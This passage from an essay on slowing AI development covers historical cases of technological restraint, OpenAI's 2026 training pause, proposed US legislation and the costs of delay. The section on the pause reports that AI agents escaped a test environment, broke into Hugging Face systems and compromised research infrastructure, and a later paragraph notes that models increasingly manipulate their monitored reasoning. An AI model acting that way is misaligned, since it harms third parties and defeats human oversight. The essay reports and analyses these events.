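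Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular, because the proposed remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument has some merit, since a defender who finds a security flaw first can repair it. But it justifies training them quickly only if defenders get to use the new models before attackers have anything as good.

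Researchers can also change the order by choosing what to publish. Grace mentions that in the 1940s, the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged for journals to hold back nuclear research that could have helped Germany. Such secrecy slows some groups more than others, so it can matter even when it doesn't slow the field as a whole.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists about ten areas in which people seem to have slowed valuable technologies over safety or ethics. In one, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that people "make real choices about technology", and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than most people think. Of the four cases in the table, two appear on her list in the same form, one falls under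 her broader entry on gene splicing, and the fourth, supersonic airliners, is one of Thiel's examples.

| Technology | What people held back | Who held it back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms | Some gene-splicing experiments | Biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health | About seven months in 1974–75, followed by rules that loosened over several years |
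| Human cloning | The birth of cloned babies | Dozens of governments, with the support of most scientists | Since 1997, when researchers announced Dolly, a cloned sheep |
| Supersonic airliners | An American airliner, then civil supersonic flight over American land | Congress in 1971 and the Federal Aviation Administration in 1973 | About 50 years, until President Trump ordered an end to the ban in 2025 |
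| Nuclear power | New plants and, in some countries, existing ones | Local campaigners, voters, governments and regulators | Since the 1960s in parts of the United States, 1987 in Italy and 2011 in Germany |

The biologists who stopped their gene-splicing experiments feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules matched to each experiment's risk. The halt did little lasting harm to the field, and American regulators approved its first drug, human insulin, in 1982. Agreement was fairly easy because few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public grants, and hardly any company earned money from it. AI companies, by contrast, have billions of dollars in revenue and expensive data centres to pay for.

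Human cloning is the best example of lasting restraint, since countries have refrained from it without a binding worldwide treaty. Grace notes that they have also refrained from genetically modifying people, even though doing so might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there. But few parents want a cloned child, and Barnett and colleagues pointed out that cloning, unlike AI, would benefit a country too slowly to be tempting.

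It is hard to tell how far political choice, rather than cost, held back supersonic airliners. People on the ground hated sonic booms, which helped to turn American politicians against the aircraft. But Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, also burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and few travellers could afford the fares. Airlines might have bought very few supersonic aircraft even without the American ban on supersonic passenger flights over land. AI, by contrast, gets cheaper every year, and nobody has yet experienced its worst risks.

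Nuclear power was a more valuable technology to give up. Drawing on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, Korzekwa reports that some countries restricting it have forgone tens of billions of dollars and the chance to save thousands of lives a year. In the United States, safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* traces opposition to nuclear power from a Californian plant cancelled in 1964 to Italy's 1987 referendum and Germany's 2011 decision to close its reactors.

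The restrictions also slowed improvement in the technology itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a roughly constant percentage. Then countries built fewer plants, engineers learned less, and costs stayed high, which discouraged further building. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 per cent, missing three doublings leaves the cost at 1/0.8³, or nearly twice what it would have been. This is Kurzweil's feedback loop in reverse, so a temporary restriction can have a lasting effect.

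Korzekwa doubts that restraint would work as well for AI. Anyone can see early on that a company is building a nuclear plant, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that updates a search engine. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world, so preventing most projects might not be enough. The benefits of nuclear power also went largely to the public, as cleaner air, while AI companies can keep much of the value they create. Korzekwa is uncertain who stood to gain in his cases, and he considers this the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation.

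His third case, geoengineering, shows how much a few people can matter. For decades, climate scientists largely avoided research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. After the prominent scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers rose more than 20-fold within two years. A small research community can keep up such a taboo, but AI already has far too many researchers with careers invested in it for one to last.

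The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a way to predict when restraint will last. He argues that technological determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on scale. A company or government has real choices over a few years. Over many decades and countries, military and economic competition favours those who adopt the most useful technologies, and others must copy them or lose influence. Cloning and supersonic travel offered little such advantage, so people could go without them. AI offers both military and economic advantages, so Dafoe's account suggests that people have more control over when it arrives than over whether it does.

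### OpenAI's training pause in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back some of its research and published data on what happened to the chips. In July, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release.

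On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions for its Astra models because early evidence suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this could be the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk.

After the July shutdown, the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their systems. Work on Astra also fell, and until 6 August most of it was testing of the new safeguards. In the week after the August restrictions, the number of chips assigned to Astra fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. According to OpenAI's September report, the increase offset about 85 per cent of Astra's decline.

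These percentages imply that for every 100 chips used for Astra before 7 August, about 293 were used for other models. The restrictions freed 59 of the 100, and about 50 of those went to other models. Total use therefore fell by only 9 chips out of 393, or about 2 per cent.

This was close to a natural experiment, because the restrictions affected one group of models while researchers kept access to the chips. The evidence covers only reinforcement learning at one company over one week, and a chip working on another model may contribute less to progress than one working on Astra. Still, the result suggests that a rule against one activity will mostly move research elsewhere if the compute stays available. The July shutdown affected a service that many projects shared, which left researchers fewer alternatives.

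OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training can hardly have changed the date of human-level AI. OpenAI had about 28 per cent of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, so if it had stopped everything for two weeks, the five together would have lost about four days' work. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, but the company began to release Astra in early September.

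The new safeguards could slow research for longer than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds about 20 per cent to the compute it requires. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about a sixth less compute for the activity itself.

### Who wants to slow down

In September, Pachocki called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that no lab had solved monitoring or alignment (making AI act as people intend) well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, but newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without it. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

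Yet he also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't make a great acceleration the right choice for researchers as a group. A leading company is thus in much the position Vinge's competition argument describes, preferring a slower race but unwilling to drop out.

Other companies have been cautious about following OpenAI. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement supporting a slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing", but Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

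Members of Congress have proposed mandatory limits, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals that would each create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

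A rule that applies only at release would do little to slow AI research, because a company could still use an unreleased model to develop the next one. The SAFE AI Act would address this more directly, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

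Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban is closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, but legislators would have to define it carefully because almost every AI company already uses AI to help build its next models.

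In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that changes in people and organisations will mostly set the pace of its effects. For example, if a treatment takes four years to invent and eight to test and approve, using AI to cut the invention to a month would shorten the wait for patients from twelve years to about eight. To shorten it further, regulators and hospitals would have to change how they work.

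This matters for Kurzweil's prediction because he defines the Singularity by its effect on human history. A very capable model that few institutions can use wouldn't meet that definition. But the argument applies less to AI research itself, because a handful of companies do most of it, and they can reorganise quickly and adopt a better training method without anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence.

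### Enforcement, rivals and delayed benefits

Any slowdown has to be enforceable. Some supporters of a slowdown want a fixed limit on the compute that developers may use to train a model. The chips are expensive and a few large companies own most of them, so inspectors would at least know where to look. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, in five years a developer will need only 1/243 as much compute to reach the same capability. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year.

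Kurzweil raised the objection of rival countries in 2023. Grace quotes a similar argument from the writer Scott Alexander, who worried that a campaign for caution would mainly slow the United States and leave the outcome to less careful developers elsewhere. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so if American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued at the same pace, the American lead would last about seven months. It might last longer, because Chinese developers also learn from American models.

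Grace replies that coordination doesn't always require a world government or unusual self-sacrifice. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody thinks it would benefit them. Likewise, as in the game between two countries, governments that all feared the same disaster would have less reason to race, but so far they disagree about the danger.

A slowdown would also delay benefits. Kurzweil asks whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that research on their treatments had stopped. Past restraint has sometimes done harm. Korzekwa reports that deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but ethical rules and cautious review boards hindered such trials. He notes that regulators take the blame when they approve something harmful but rarely when they hold back something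 good.

Even if the benefits of AI are very large, however, delaying it could save lives on balance. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of some 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a far more optimistic assumption than Kurzweil's, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.73 per cent of the population. Counting only people alive now, the delay would still save more lives than were lost to it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.73 percentage points.

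How much a delay would lower the risk depends on what people do with the time. Grace lists several arguments that faster progress might be safer, including the idea that researchers do their most useful safety work just before dangerous systems arrive. On that view, a year's pause would achieve little today but could achieve far more shortly before such a system arrived, provided that companies used it to test and secure their models instead of moving their chips to the next project.
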